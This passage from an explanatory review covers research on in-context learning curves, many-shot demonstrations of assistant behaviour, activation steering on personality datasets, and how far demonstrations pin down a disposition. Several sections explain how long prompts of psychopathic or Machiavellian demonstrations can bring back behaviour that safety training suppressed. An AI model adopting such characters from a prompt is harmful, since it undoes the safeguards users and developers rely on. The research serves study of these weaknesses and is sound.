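The researchers then fitted the same formulas to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The tests covered common-sense facts, logic problems, three personality questionnaires and harmful requests, with 50 long prompts for each model and test. Average errors ranged from 0.160 for the logistic law to 0.168 for the power law, with the Bayesian law at 0.163, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference is compatible with how these models behave, but don't claim to have proved that the models perform it. The Bayesian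 law's good fit isn't proof, because curves with no theory behind them fit as well.

### What further training does to the curve

Researchers can use the same law to study what post-training changes. Post-training is everything developers do to a model's weights after pretraining, including instruction fine-tuning. It could lower ρ⁺ by making a behavior less likely at the start, or lower P⁺ by damaging the model's knowledge of the behavior.

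Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On the personality questionnaires, which test for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, the tuned model had a lower prior for the unwanted behavior, but its posterior still approached 1 as demonstrations accumulated. They interpret this as evidence that post-training mostly lowers the prior of a behavior and leaves it learnable from context. A long prompt may therefore still bring back unsafe behavior that a model was trained to avoid.

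The fitted values of K and P⁺ changed with tuning, as did the prior. On the three questionnaires, K was between 0.11 and 0.16 in the base model and between 0.03 and 0.07 in the tuned model. A lower K doesn't necessarily mean slower learning, because the evidence in a demonstration also depends on the ratio of P⁺ to P⁻. P⁺ rose from about 0.6 in the base model to nearly 1 in the tuned one. Because the questions have yes-or-no answers, a P⁺ of 0.6 means that even a base model that was certain which personality to adopt would have given that personality's answer only slightly more often than chance.

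Instruction tuning thus seems to have made the model better at playing a personality once the demonstrations had selected it, including personalities the training was meant to suppress. The base model also got worse with long prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

Experiments on GINC suggest that "only the prior changes" is a reasonable description of light fine-tuning, but not of post-training in general. When Arora and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on one of the five sources, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to that source after a certain amount of training, and larger models needed more. With enough fine-tuning, the models' knowledge of the other sources also deteriorated. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, lowered the fitted probabilities even for the source it was supposed to favor.

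### Personality questions and a four-number formula

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied the personality case in more detail. They used five datasets of 1,000 questions each. Three portray a psychopathic, a Machiavellian and a narcissistic character, and the other two portray a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Every question asks whether a statement is something the model would say. The character answers "yes" to half the statements and "no" to the rest, so a model that only learned to say "yes" would be right half the time.

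A demonstration is one question and the answer the character would give. The researchers put up to 128 of them in the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, added a new question, and recorded the probability the model gave the character's answer. They did this for 25 numbers of demonstrations, averaging the results of 100 random selections for each number.

They also used activation steering to vary the model's starting point without changing the prompt. This method adds a fixed vector to the numbers that one layer of the network computes. The vector is the average difference between the model's internal states on answers that fit the character and on answers that don't. They could add more or less of it, or subtract it to push the model away from the character.

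Their formula combines the two influences:

log odds = b + γ · N^(1−α) + a · m

belief = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

N is the number of demonstrations, and b is the log of the prior odds for the character, which is negative for an unlikely one. The number γ sets how much evidence the demonstrations provide, and α sets how quickly additional ones lose value. The strength of the steering is m, and a measures the model's sensitivity to it. Bigelow and colleagues treat belief in the character as equal to the probability of the character's answer, so the curve always rises toward 1. (Equation 5 in the paper puts minus signs in front of the prior and the evidence. This conflicts with equations 3 and 9 and would make belief fall as evidence came in.)

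The exponent 1 − α is the main departure from the earlier Bayesian curves. In Arora and colleagues' law, every matching answer adds the same amount of evidence, so the evidence grows in proportion to N. Earlier experiments had found that a model's predictions improve more slowly than that, along a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore give each successive demonstration less weight, following a derivation from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). The nth demonstration contributes evidence proportional to 1/n^α, so the total after N demonstrations grows roughly as N^(1−α)/(1−α).

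If α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the total evidence is the square root of N. Four demonstrations then supply 2 units and 100 supply 10. The first demonstration adds 1 unit, and the hundredth adds 0.05. An ideal learner receiving independent evidence would have α = 0, so Bayes' rule doesn't require the discount, which is a correction to make the formula match real models.

### How the prior affects where a curve flattens

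With the same values and no steering, we can compare an unlikely character (b = −6) with a fairly likely one (b = −1). We chose these round numbers for illustration.

| Demonstrations | Belief in the unlikely character | Belief in the likely character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 27% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 2% | 73% |
| 16 | 12% | 95% |
| 36 | 50% | 99.3% |
| 64 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 98% | over 99.9% |

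An experimenter who stopped at 16 demonstrations would conclude that the likely character had plateaued and that the unlikely one had barely responded. After 16 demonstrations, the likely character has less than 5 points left to gain. The unlikely one gains 86 points between 16 and 100, although each demonstration carries as much evidence for one character as for the other.

Bigelow and colleagues call the number of demonstrations at which belief reaches 50% the crossover point. Setting the log odds to zero gives

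N* = [−(b + a · m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

which is 36 for the unlikely character and 1 for the likely one. Steering moves the crossover by changing the starting point. If a · m is 3, the unlikely character needs 9 demonstrations to reach 50% instead of 36.

In the example with the assistant and the forum thread, the prior had little influence on when the curve flattened, but the discount makes the prior matter much more. With γ = 1 and no discount, a prior of 0.05 reaches even odds after about 3 demonstrations and a prior of one in a million after about 14. Setting α = 0.5 squares the unrounded counts, giving about 9 and 191. The gap widens because a less likely behavior needs more evidence, and each additional demonstration supplies less of it.

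The formula has no term for breadth, so breadth alone does not make a learning curve flatten early. Psychopathy and an interest in science can both affect answers on many subjects, yet one may need dozens of demonstrations and the other only a few. The curve for a broad disposition flattens early if the model already assigns that disposition a high probability, or if each demonstration is strong evidence for it.

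It can be hard to tell those two causes apart. If γ were 3 instead of 1, the unlikely character with b = −6 would reach 50% after 4 demonstrations and 95% after 9, sooner than the likely character does in the table. The two would still differ with no demonstrations, where the unlikely character starts at 0.2% and the likely one at 27%. To conclude from an early plateau in assistant behavior that a helpful assistant is a likely character for a base model, we would also need to know how often the model behaves like one with no demonstrations.

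### How well the formula matches the models

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on data they had left out when fitting it. Across the five datasets, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave. The correlation was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, two models of similar size. For the crossover points, the correlation was 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

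The left-out data were steering strengths, usually three neighboring values at a time, and the fit included every number of demonstrations at the other strengths. A correlation of 0.98 therefore shows that the formula can fill in the curve for a new steering strength, but not that it can predict the results with 128 demonstrations from those with 10. Arora and colleagues tested that kind of forecast only on their small synthetic models. The correlation is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because the curves have long stretches near 1 that any S-shaped formula would get right.

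The steering results are more informative about the prior. Steering toward a character shifted the whole learning curve to the left, so the model needed fewer demonstrations to reach the same probability, and steering away from the character shifted it to the right. The demonstrations were the same kind in every case, so the shift is good evidence that the starting point affects where a curve flattens. But very strong steering made the answers approach chance, and in at least one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

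Other tests in the paper used traits to which the model assigned a higher initial probability, including an interest in science, an interest in music and a desire to create allies. In some of these cases, belief rose more sharply or leveled off earlier than for the unlikely characters. The formula fitted these traits less well, with a correlation of 0.87.

The researchers also tested a narrow task, in which the model labeled financial news as positive, neutral or negative after they had swapped the meanings of the labels. Llama needed substantially more demonstrations for this than for the personalities, which is the paper's clearest example of a narrow task taking longer than a broad one. This makes sense if the prior matters, because pretraining data contains plenty of ruthless characters and very few texts in which "positive" means something else.

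The strength of the evidence also differs between personalities. Narcissism had a later crossover than the other four, and steering affected it less. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that its demonstrations carry a weaker signal. Arora and colleagues' fits to the same model are consistent with this, as K was 0.026 for narcissism and more than 0.06 for both Machiavellianism and psychopathy. A narcissist's answers may be harder to tell from a confident person's.

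The number of demonstrations at which a personality levels off depends on the model's size as well as the personality. Llama-3.1-70B began to match the characters after only a few demonstrations. It may have given them higher priors or extracted more evidence from each answer, and either would make the curve level off sooner. A count measured on a model with 8 billion parameters may therefore be too high for the much larger models in use now.

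### What yes-or-no averages leave out

Bigelow and colleagues consider only two possibilities at a time, the character and everything else. A real prompt can support many characters at once, such as a cautious assistant, a blunt one and a flattering one, and the model's belief might shift among them without following a simple S-shaped curve. The yes-or-no format also removes most of the difficulty of specifying a disposition, because a model that has identified the character only has to choose one of two words. These curves therefore measure selection of the character and contain almost no information about its details.

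The choice of datasets also affects the result. The researchers picked behaviors that started out unlikely and that they expected the model to perform almost perfectly within 128 demonstrations. This made sense for studying a complete curve, but it excludes dispositions that the model learns only partway or not at all.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the same updating inside the model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of statements in the voice of a psychopathic character and asked it for another. They measured how far the model's internal state had moved toward the typical state for that character, as opposed to those for two other characters. The score was 0.33 with no statements, 0.50 with 4, 0.60 with 16, 0.73 with 64 and 0.95 with 128. The score at 128 is near 1 partly because the typical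 state was an average over prompts of that length.

Yan and colleagues repeated the measurement with five characters and yes-or-no questions. The internal score correlated at 0.92 with the log odds of the model's answers, which suggests that "belief" in the formula corresponds to something in the network. But the score leveled off at about 0.7. They offer one possible explanation as a heuristic: some answers are weak evidence of who gave them. If a statement is typical of only one of the five characters, a "yes" identifies that character and provides about 2.3 bits, while a "no" only rules that character out and provides about 0.3 bits. They describe their results on pretrained models as qualitative evidence because the correct posterior is unknown.

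Averaging can also hide the shape of individual curves. If each prompt made the model switch suddenly, but at a different point, the average would still rise smoothly. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over 100 prompts and report that it describes the averages better than it describes the raw data.

Averaging over characters can create a plateau. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 first-person biographical facts about a historical character, without the character's name. Ten of the 15 characters were real people, such as Charles Darwin, and five were generic, such as a 1930s radio engineer. They then asked the model open-ended questions about its name, birthplace, era, occupation and the most important person in its life. A judge model decided whether each answer came from the character.

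On average, the model adopted the identity in 0.3% of answers after 4 facts, 25% after 10, 47% after 20 and 50% after 32. The average seems to level off near 50%, but few individual characters may have been close to that, since the more famous ones reached 80 to 100% and more obscure ones stayed at 0%. We would expect this if famous characters have higher priors, although fame probably also makes the facts stronger evidence, because a model can't recognize a biography it has barely seen.

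The model adopted the identity of all 15 characters every time a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) described them directly. It therefore failed with obscure characters because it didn't select them, not because it couldn't play them. The researchers also asked broader questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had the judge rate from 0 to 100 how well the answers fit the character. The average rating was 30 with 32 facts, 59 with the system prompt and 87 after fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character.

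## Many-shot experiments on assistant behavior and on narrow tasks

Most of the personality curves come from yes-or-no questions, but an assistant writes whole replies, and someone has to judge their quality. The main experiment on how such replies improve with more demonstrations, from 2024, used two base models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It built on a 2023 prompt that contained only three demonstrations.

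### Three demonstrations in a careful style

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, began by examining what assistant training changes in a model. They went through replies by Llama-2-7b-chat, a trained assistant from Meta, one token at a time. At each position, they gave the base version of the model the same request and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and one of its top three 92.2% of the time.

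The two models differed mostly on stylistic tokens, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the differences were largest near the start of a reply. Lin and colleagues concluded that assistant training mainly teaches a style and that the knowledge in the answers comes from pretraining. The comparison makes the base model look better than it is, because the chat model has always written the beginning of the reply. A base model may continue well from a polite opening that it would never have produced.

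Their prompt, URIAL, is meant to make the base model open its replies that way. It has three fixed demonstrations and a short set of written rules, 1,011 tokens in all. In the demonstrations, the assistant restates the question in a friendly way, uses numbered points where they suit the question, and closes with a summary. In one, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea, and suggests better ones.

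Lin and colleagues tested the prompt on 1,000 requests, with OpenAI models scoring the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities. These are the results for Llama-2-7b.

| Method | Average of six qualities | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Three plain demonstrations | 3.18 | 1.97 |
| Three demonstrations similar to the request | 3.72 | 2.17 |
| URIAL, three demonstrations | 4.33 | 4.29 |
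| URIAL, eight demonstrations | 4.37 | 4.97 |
| Meta's trained assistant | 4.47 | 5.00 |

Three demonstrations in a careful style did far better than three plain ones. The written rules account for some of the improvement, but probably not much, since Huang and colleagues found that rules add little to the average once a prompt contains good demonstrations.

Three and eight demonstrations scored nearly the same in this work, with 4.33 for three and 4.37 for eight on Llama-2-7b, and 4.63 and 4.62 on Mistral-7B, although Zhao and colleagues later cited it as showing that three beat eight. On Llama, safety rose by 0.68 with eight demonstrations, while each of the other five qualities fell by between 0.02 and 0.20. One of the five extra demonstrations was about safety, and the others covered mathematics, coding, poetry and a practical procedure. The model already behaved like an assistant with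 three demonstrations, and the additional ones seem to have taught it more about when to refuse.

With the larger Llama-2-70b, one demonstration plus the rules scored 4.62 and three scored 4.74, compared with 3.33 for no demonstrations. The first demonstration accounted for more than 90% of the gain from zero to three. But these averages are close to the maximum of 5, which left little room to measure further improvement.

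### From 3 demonstrations to 250

Zhao and colleagues used a more demanding test, MT-Bench. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades the replies from 1 to 10. Most base models scored clearly lower with URIAL than after their developer's own fine-tuning. Averaged over both turns, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.13 with URIAL and 8.00 after Meta's fine-tuning. GPT-4-Base scored 6.50 with URIAL, and the finished GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 8.99. On the first turn, only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored higher with URIAL, and Lin and colleagues had tested both.

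Zhao and colleagues tested whether more demonstrations would close the gap, using two base models that accept long prompts. Mistral-7B-v0.2 has room for about 50 demonstrations, and they gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 250. They drew the demonstrations from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 requests and replies that GPT-4-Turbo wrote by combining randomly chosen pairs of skills. A typical request is for help planning a digital literacy course for seniors. The researchers repeated each test with five random draws and kept URIAL's written rules in every prompt.

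First-turn scores rose with 3, 10 and 20 demonstrations on both models, and going beyond 30 brought no clear benefit. On Llama, scores fell slightly beyond 100. Also including URIAL's own three demonstrations in the prompt made no significant difference.

A second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, shows the same pattern in more detail. It has 805 single-turn requests, and a judge model compares each reply with GPT-4-Turbo's reply to the same request. The figures are the percentages of comparisons won, adjusted for reply length and averaged over three runs.

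| Demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| 20 | 13.2 | 15.2 |
| 30 | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| 40 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| 50 | 13.8 | 15.5 |

A single demonstration produced about three-quarters of Mistral's total gain and a little under half of Llama's. Both models had essentially stopped improving by 10 demonstrations. Mistral then lost 2.4 points between 10 and 30, more than its runs varied at those two lengths, and regained about half of that by 50. An even match with GPT-4-Turbo would be 50%, so the top of the scale doesn't explain why the curves flattened.

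Scores on the follow-up questions in MT-Bench fell as the number of demonstrations grew, and eventually dropped below the score with no demonstrations. Every SkillMix demonstration ends after one reply, and Zhao and colleagues suspect the models copied this pattern instead of adapting to a longer conversation.

Extending URIAL's three demonstrations to two turns each raised Llama's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, but Mistral's only from 5.55 to 5.68. Adding three two-turn SkillMix demonstrations to URIAL under a separate heading raised the scores to 6.71 for Llama and 6.31 for Mistral. The long prompts, with hundreds of demonstrations, had done harm on follow-up questions because of what those demonstrations covered, whereas three two-turn demonstrations helped. The two-turn demonstrations also stopped helping after a handful, since using six SkillMix demonstrations instead of three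 lowered the scores to 6.33 and 5.78.

### What a demonstration has to get right

If the first few demonstrations produce most of the gain, the choice of demonstrations should matter. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 SkillMix examples, one at a time, as a fourth demonstration after URIAL's three, and kept the one that gave the best first-turn score. They then searched a smaller pool for a fifth and a sixth. Llama's score rose from 6.95 to 7.61 with the fourth demonstration, and the next two together added only 0.20. Mistral's rose from 7.00 to 7.52 and then fell to 7.43.

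On both models, the prompt with one well-chosen addition matched the best score from any number of random demonstrations, so the plateau must have been near 7.5 for Mistral and 7.6 for Llama. With no demonstrations, Mistral scored 6.52 and Llama scored 6.25. Their official fine-tuned versions scored 8.06 and 8.27. Demonstrations therefore closed roughly two-thirds of the gap to the fine-tuned versions before they stopped helping.

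Some of the benefit of the search is probably luck, because the researchers chose the demonstrations by their scores on the same 80 questions. On AlpacaEval, the first addition raised Llama's score from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral's from 8.2% to 7.5%. In separate runs, both models scored about 15% with ten random SkillMix demonstrations. Which demonstrations help may also depend on the model. When Zhao and colleagues gave two other base models the demonstrations they had found for Mistral, the scores sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

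Another experiment broke the connection between requests and replies. The table gives first-turn scores for versions of the six-demonstration prompt.

| Content of the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Six correct pairs | 7.43 | 7.81 |
| The replies without the requests | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| The requests without the replies | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Each reply moved to another request in the prompt | 5.59 | 2.13 |
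| Replies to other requests of the same category | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Replies to requests of other categories | 1.50 | 4.36 |

All three kinds of mismatch made the models perform worse than they did with no demonstrations, whereas Min and colleagues found that random labels lowered performance on classification tasks by only a few points. A random label is still a permitted answer, so the prompt still identifies the task. An essay on machine learning in reply to a question about cooking is good evidence that the writer ignores questions, and a model that infers such a writer will ignore the next question too. If this explanation is right, more mismatched pairs should do more damage. Six demonstrations did more damage than three in four of six comparisons, which is only weak support.

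The replies alone still gave about half the benefit of the correct pairs. A model can evidently pick up much of an assistant's manner from a few answers without seeing the questions.

Removing URIAL's written rules made no clear difference on either turn of MT-Bench, but MT-Bench doesn't test refusals, where the rules may matter more. When Huang and colleagues added the rules to the three demonstrations on the smallest Llama-2, without special formatting, the safety score rose from 4.17 to 5.00 and the helpfulness score fell from 4.36 to 4.25.

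The method of choosing each token was surprisingly important. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and applied a penalty for repetition. With those settings, Mistral scored 6.61 without demonstrations and 7.00 with URIAL. Without demonstrations, Mistral's scores depended heavily on the settings, while the fine-tuned version did well with almost any of them.

The fitted learning curves don't show how often a base model acts as an assistant before it has seen any demonstrations. The score of 6.61 on MT-Bench suggests that it often does, at least with careful token selection. The prior for the assistant would then be high, and performance would plateau early. But without demonstrations, the same two models won only 3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, and a single demonstration raised that rate several times over. Either the prior is lower than MT-Bench suggests, or the demonstration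 taught the models a style that the AlpacaEval judge rates especially highly.

Demonstrations add little when a model has already been trained as an assistant. Compared with an empty prompt, the URIAL prompt lowered the fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2's score from 7.92 to 7.58 on the first turn and from 7.18 to 6.48 on the second.

### Fine-tuning on the same examples

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned both base models on the SkillMix examples, using from 3 to all 4,000 of them. Comparing fine-tuning with prompting shows whether the additional examples contained useful information that the prompted models failed to use.

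On Mistral, fine-tuning and prompting gave almost identical first-turn scores up to 50 examples, the most that fit in the prompt. Beyond 50, fine-tuning kept improving the model and brought it close to the official assistant. Prompting gained little between 30 and 50 examples, and because the two methods scored almost the same in that range, fine-tuning can't have gained much there either. Twenty more examples may have been too few to make a visible difference by either method.

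On Llama, prompting outperformed fine-tuning with 3 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompts, which contained 20 or 30. The additional data may not account for all of fine-tuning's improvement, because the runs with 1,000 or more examples went through the data 15 times and the smaller runs only 6 times.

Fine-tuning did better than prompting on follow-up questions for both models. Adding single-turn examples raised the second-turn scores of the fine-tuned models and lowered those of the prompted ones. The examples evidently contained something that helps in longer conversations, but the models learned it only through fine-tuning.

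The quality of the examples mattered for both prompting and fine-tuning. At every size, both did worse with Evol-Instruct, an older and less carefully produced dataset, than with SkillMix.

Zhao and colleagues also compared each adapted version of Mistral with the base model, token by token, on 25 SkillMix replies. URIAL substantially changed the model's predictions for only the first few tokens of a reply, and the difference then dropped to nearly zero. Fine-tuning on just three examples changed them throughout the reply.

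Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, observed the same early effect in Llama-2-7b and built a method on it. The method keeps the demonstrations in the prompt while the model writes ten tokens, then removes the demonstrations and lets the model finish. To preserve some of their influence, it copies part of the network's internal state at the marker between request and reply. This worked better than leaving the demonstrations in place on the Llama-2 and Mistral models they tested. Once a reply has begun in the right manner, its opening seems to provide much of the evidence that the demonstrations provided at first.

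Official assistants have usually been trained on far more than 4,000 examples, and part of their lead has little to do with disposition. For Llama-3.1-8B, four of MT-Bench's eight question categories (coding, mathematics, reasoning and extracting information from text) accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between URIAL and the official version. URIAL scored 3.25 in mathematics and 9.00 in the humanities, compared with 6.50 and 9.80 for the official version. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the gap was more evenly spread, though there was no real difference in mathematics and a large one in role-play.

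### Narrow tasks that keep improving

Tasks with many labels contrast most strongly with assistant behavior. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested several models with about 7 billion parameters on five datasets, where the task was to sort questions or short messages into 6 to 151 categories. They averaged results over ten random orderings of the training examples. Going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama-2-7b by 36.8 points on average, and by 50.8 points on one dataset. Accuracy was still rising past 2,000 demonstrations.

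This experiment also tested Mistral-7B-v0.2, which reached 90.6% accuracy on Clinic-150, the dataset with 151 categories. Its best result there came with the longest prompt, so its early plateau on assistant behavior doesn't mean that it can't use long prompts.

The number of categories explains a lot of the difference. Ten demonstrations can show at most 10 of the 151 categories in Clinic-150, so the model has to guess what the rest mean from their names. Showing each category once or twice takes hundreds more. Bertsch and colleagues think the model mostly looks up similar examples in its prompt, and that a longer prompt helps because it is more likely to contain one. As evidence, they report that on banking requests, choosing demonstrations similar to each question beat choosing them at random by 51.5 points with one demonstration in the prompt, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500.

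On one task with longer outputs, summarizing chat conversations, scores kept improving up to at least 250 demonstrations, so an open-ended answer doesn't by itself cause an early plateau.

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of tasks, including translation into languages with little training text. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that these experiments showed strong gains with up to hundreds of demonstrations, and that on some tasks the models matched or came close to specialized systems. But the trend depended on the task, and the longest prompt didn't always give the best result.

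Larger models can stop improving sooner. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations from Clinic-150. Accuracy rose, then leveled off fairly early. At least part of the rise came from learning the exact category names, since these two models, unlike the smaller ones, were free to answer with labels that didn't exist. Each result comes from a single run, so the experiment could easily have missed small gains at higher demonstration counts.

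### Narrow tasks that level off

Work from 2025 and 2026 weakens the contrast between narrow tasks and assistant behavior. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and had models infer the new rule from up to 512 examples. The scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano rose steadily and leveled off at around 32 examples, about where the assistant curves did. Two small Qwen2.5 models learned nothing from the examples. Stating the new rule without examples beat giving 512 examples by at least 30 points, a comparison the paper illustrates with Qwen2.5 72B. This suggests that the limit there was in working out the rule from examples.

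*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on invented formal languages, sets of strings that follow a fixed grammar. At each prompt length, the researchers compared how well a model predicted strings already in its prompt with how well it predicted new ones. When the two match, more examples no longer help. In tests with up to 1,536 examples, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B reached that point before filling their context windows, and their predictions later got worse. Older models with much shorter context windows ran out of space while their predictions were still improving.

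Adding demonstrations also stops helping in translation. Salim and colleagues tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters and million-token context windows, on translation between Javanese or Sundanese and English or Indonesian. Quality rose quickly, but the gains faded after 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of demonstrations. Quality then dropped as the prompt filled the second half of the context window, in some cases to below the score with no demonstrations. The content of the prompt affected both the size of the gain and the shape of the curve. Pairs of translated sentences helped most, and plain text in the target language helped least. Surprisingly, ordinary instructions and answers written entirely in the target language did about as well as at least one of the two kinds of translated pairs.

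Those translation figures are in tokens, so the tasks can also be compared by length of text. About 50 SkillMix demonstrations fill Mistral's 32,000-token prompt, which is roughly 600 tokens each. At that length, the assistant plateau at 10 to 30 demonstrations falls between about 6,000 and 18,000 tokens. Banking demonstrations average 27 tokens, so more than 600 of them would fit in 18,000 tokens. Assistant behavior still levels off early when measured in tokens, but the difference from banking requests or translation is much smaller than when measured in demonstrations.

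Demonstrations that include worked reasoning give mixed results. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 128 such demonstrations on mathematics problems and questions about detective stories. Models that answer directly, such as Llama 3.3 70B, were unstable and often got worse as the number of demonstrations grew. Models trained to reason before answering, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, improved fairly consistently. On geometry, Qwen3-14B scored 66.2% with 16 demonstrations and 73.1% with 128, while writing 24% less reasoning per problem. With its reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8% with 128 demonstrations. On ordinary classification tasks in the same experiments, even the models that answer directly improved steadily.

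Choosing demonstrations similar to the test question helped with banking requests but not with reasoning. Two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods, so a model that copies the most similar example may use the wrong method. As the prompt grew, the order of the demonstrations mattered more for reasoning but less for classification.

Prompting and fine-tuning can diverge on a narrow task, much as they did for assistants. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), a model prompted with three mathematics examples did as well as one fine-tuned on 5,000. With more examples, the fine-tuned model kept improving, while the prompted model got worse.

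Some of these limits depend on how developers trained the model. When ordinary language models predict a category from columns of numbers, their accuracy tends to level off after a handful of demonstrations. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MachineLearningLM*, gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct extra training on prediction tasks generated from about three million artificial causal models, with up to 1,024 demonstrations in a prompt. Afterward, its accuracy on new datasets kept increasing from 8 demonstrations to 1,024, and it outperformed GPT-5-mini by about 15% on average. No one seems to have tried the equivalent for assistant behavior, which would mean training a model on many different characters so that it learns to extract more from a long list of demonstrations.

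Broad dispositions and narrow tasks therefore differ in degree. The number of separate facts the demonstrations must supply, such as the meanings of 151 labels, seems to be a better predictor than narrowness of how long adding demonstrations keeps helping.

### Newer and larger base models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the many-shot assistant experiment on a newer or larger base model. The figure of 10 to 30 demonstrations comes from two models, Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B, which are far less capable than current ones. Zhao and colleagues ran URIAL on larger models, including GPT-4-Base and Mixtral-8x22B, but didn't measure how those models' scores changed over dozens or hundreds of demonstrations.

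The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models stop improving after fewer demonstrations. Llama-3.1-70B matched the personalities in Bigelow and colleagues' tests after only a few demonstrations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leveled off early on a task where smaller models kept improving. A stronger base model might therefore recognize an assistant sooner and stop improving before 10 demonstrations. But the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 benefit from long lists of worked examples that confuse models without reasoning training, so they might also learn finer details of an assistant's behavior from later demonstrations.

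Testing this requires a strong model that has had no assistant training, and outside researchers can't always get one. Zhao and colleagues could include GPT-4-Base only because OpenAI gave them access through a program for researchers.

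## Differences between dispositions that examples do not reveal

Assistant behavior stops improving after 10 to 30 demonstrations, but the model may not have fully learned the intended disposition by then. Two dispositions can lead to the same response for every request in the prompt and every question in the benchmark, yet differ elsewhere. More demonstrations of the same kind fit both dispositions, and the benchmark score stays flat whichever one the model follows.

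### Fixing a response without fixing the disposition

A disposition is identifiable if unlimited demonstrations of the given kind would rule out every other disposition. Most users need less. Someone who wants help with gardening only needs the demonstrations to determine the responses to gardening questions, even if much of the disposition remains unknown.

In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) work out the difference exactly for a simple family of tasks. Each task has a hidden list of numbers, w, and each request is a list of the same length, x. To get the answer, multiply the lists entry by entry and add the products. With two entries, the answer is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

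Suppose a prompt contains a hundred demonstrations, all with the input (1,0) and the answer w₁. The first demonstration reveals w₁, and the other 99 repeat it. Together they determine the answer to another (1,0) request, but the answer to (0,1) is w₂, which could still be anything. For an assistant, w₁ might represent how it treats routine questions and w₂ how it behaves when an honest answer would annoy the user. A hundred demonstrations with routine questions would leave the second behavior undetermined.

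Demonstrations can also determine the answer to a request that they don't include. If the prompt contains (1,0) and (1,1), subtracting the first answer from the second gives w₂, the answer to (0,1). Alpay and Alakkad prove that the demonstrations determine an answer exactly when adding and subtracting multiples of the demonstrated inputs can produce the request. This works because the rule is known in advance to be linear. No such formula is known for honesty, so a model has to extend honest behavior to new situations using regularities it learned in pretraining.

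Under the same theory, a learning curve can flatten while most answers remain undetermined. Suppose the hidden list has ten entries, each 0 or 1, and sums are reduced to 0 if even and 1 if odd, so there are 1,024 possible requests. If the demonstrations are a random sample of all of them, 5 demonstrations determine the answers to about 3% of requests on average, 10 determine 61%, and 15 determine 98%. Suppose instead that the author only uses the 16 requests whose last six entries are zero. Ten random demonstrations then have a better than 98% chance of determining all 16 answers. Once they do, scores on a benchmark drawn from those 16 requests would stay perfect, while the answers to the other 1,008 would remain undetermined however many such demonstrations the author added.

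Some models are also poor at recognizing when the evidence leaves an answer open. In *SILICA*, Xu and Guan (2026) gave models a set of possible invented languages and clues that narrowed it to 16. In one case, "helu" meant "fox" in all 16, but half put the subject first in a sentence and half put the verb first. The prompt told the models to answer only if the answer was the same in every remaining language. Models with up to 32 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning, were about as likely to answer when the clues left the question open as when they settled it.

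A model with 235 billion parameters did better when it could reason in writing. It answered settled questions 43 percentage points more often than open ones, but it got all eight questions right in only 11 of 192 groups. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger and might do far better. But an assistant usually can't abstain. It has to respond to the (0,1) request in some manner, and if the demonstrations don't determine which, the model's prior will.

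### Why some remaining differences are harmless

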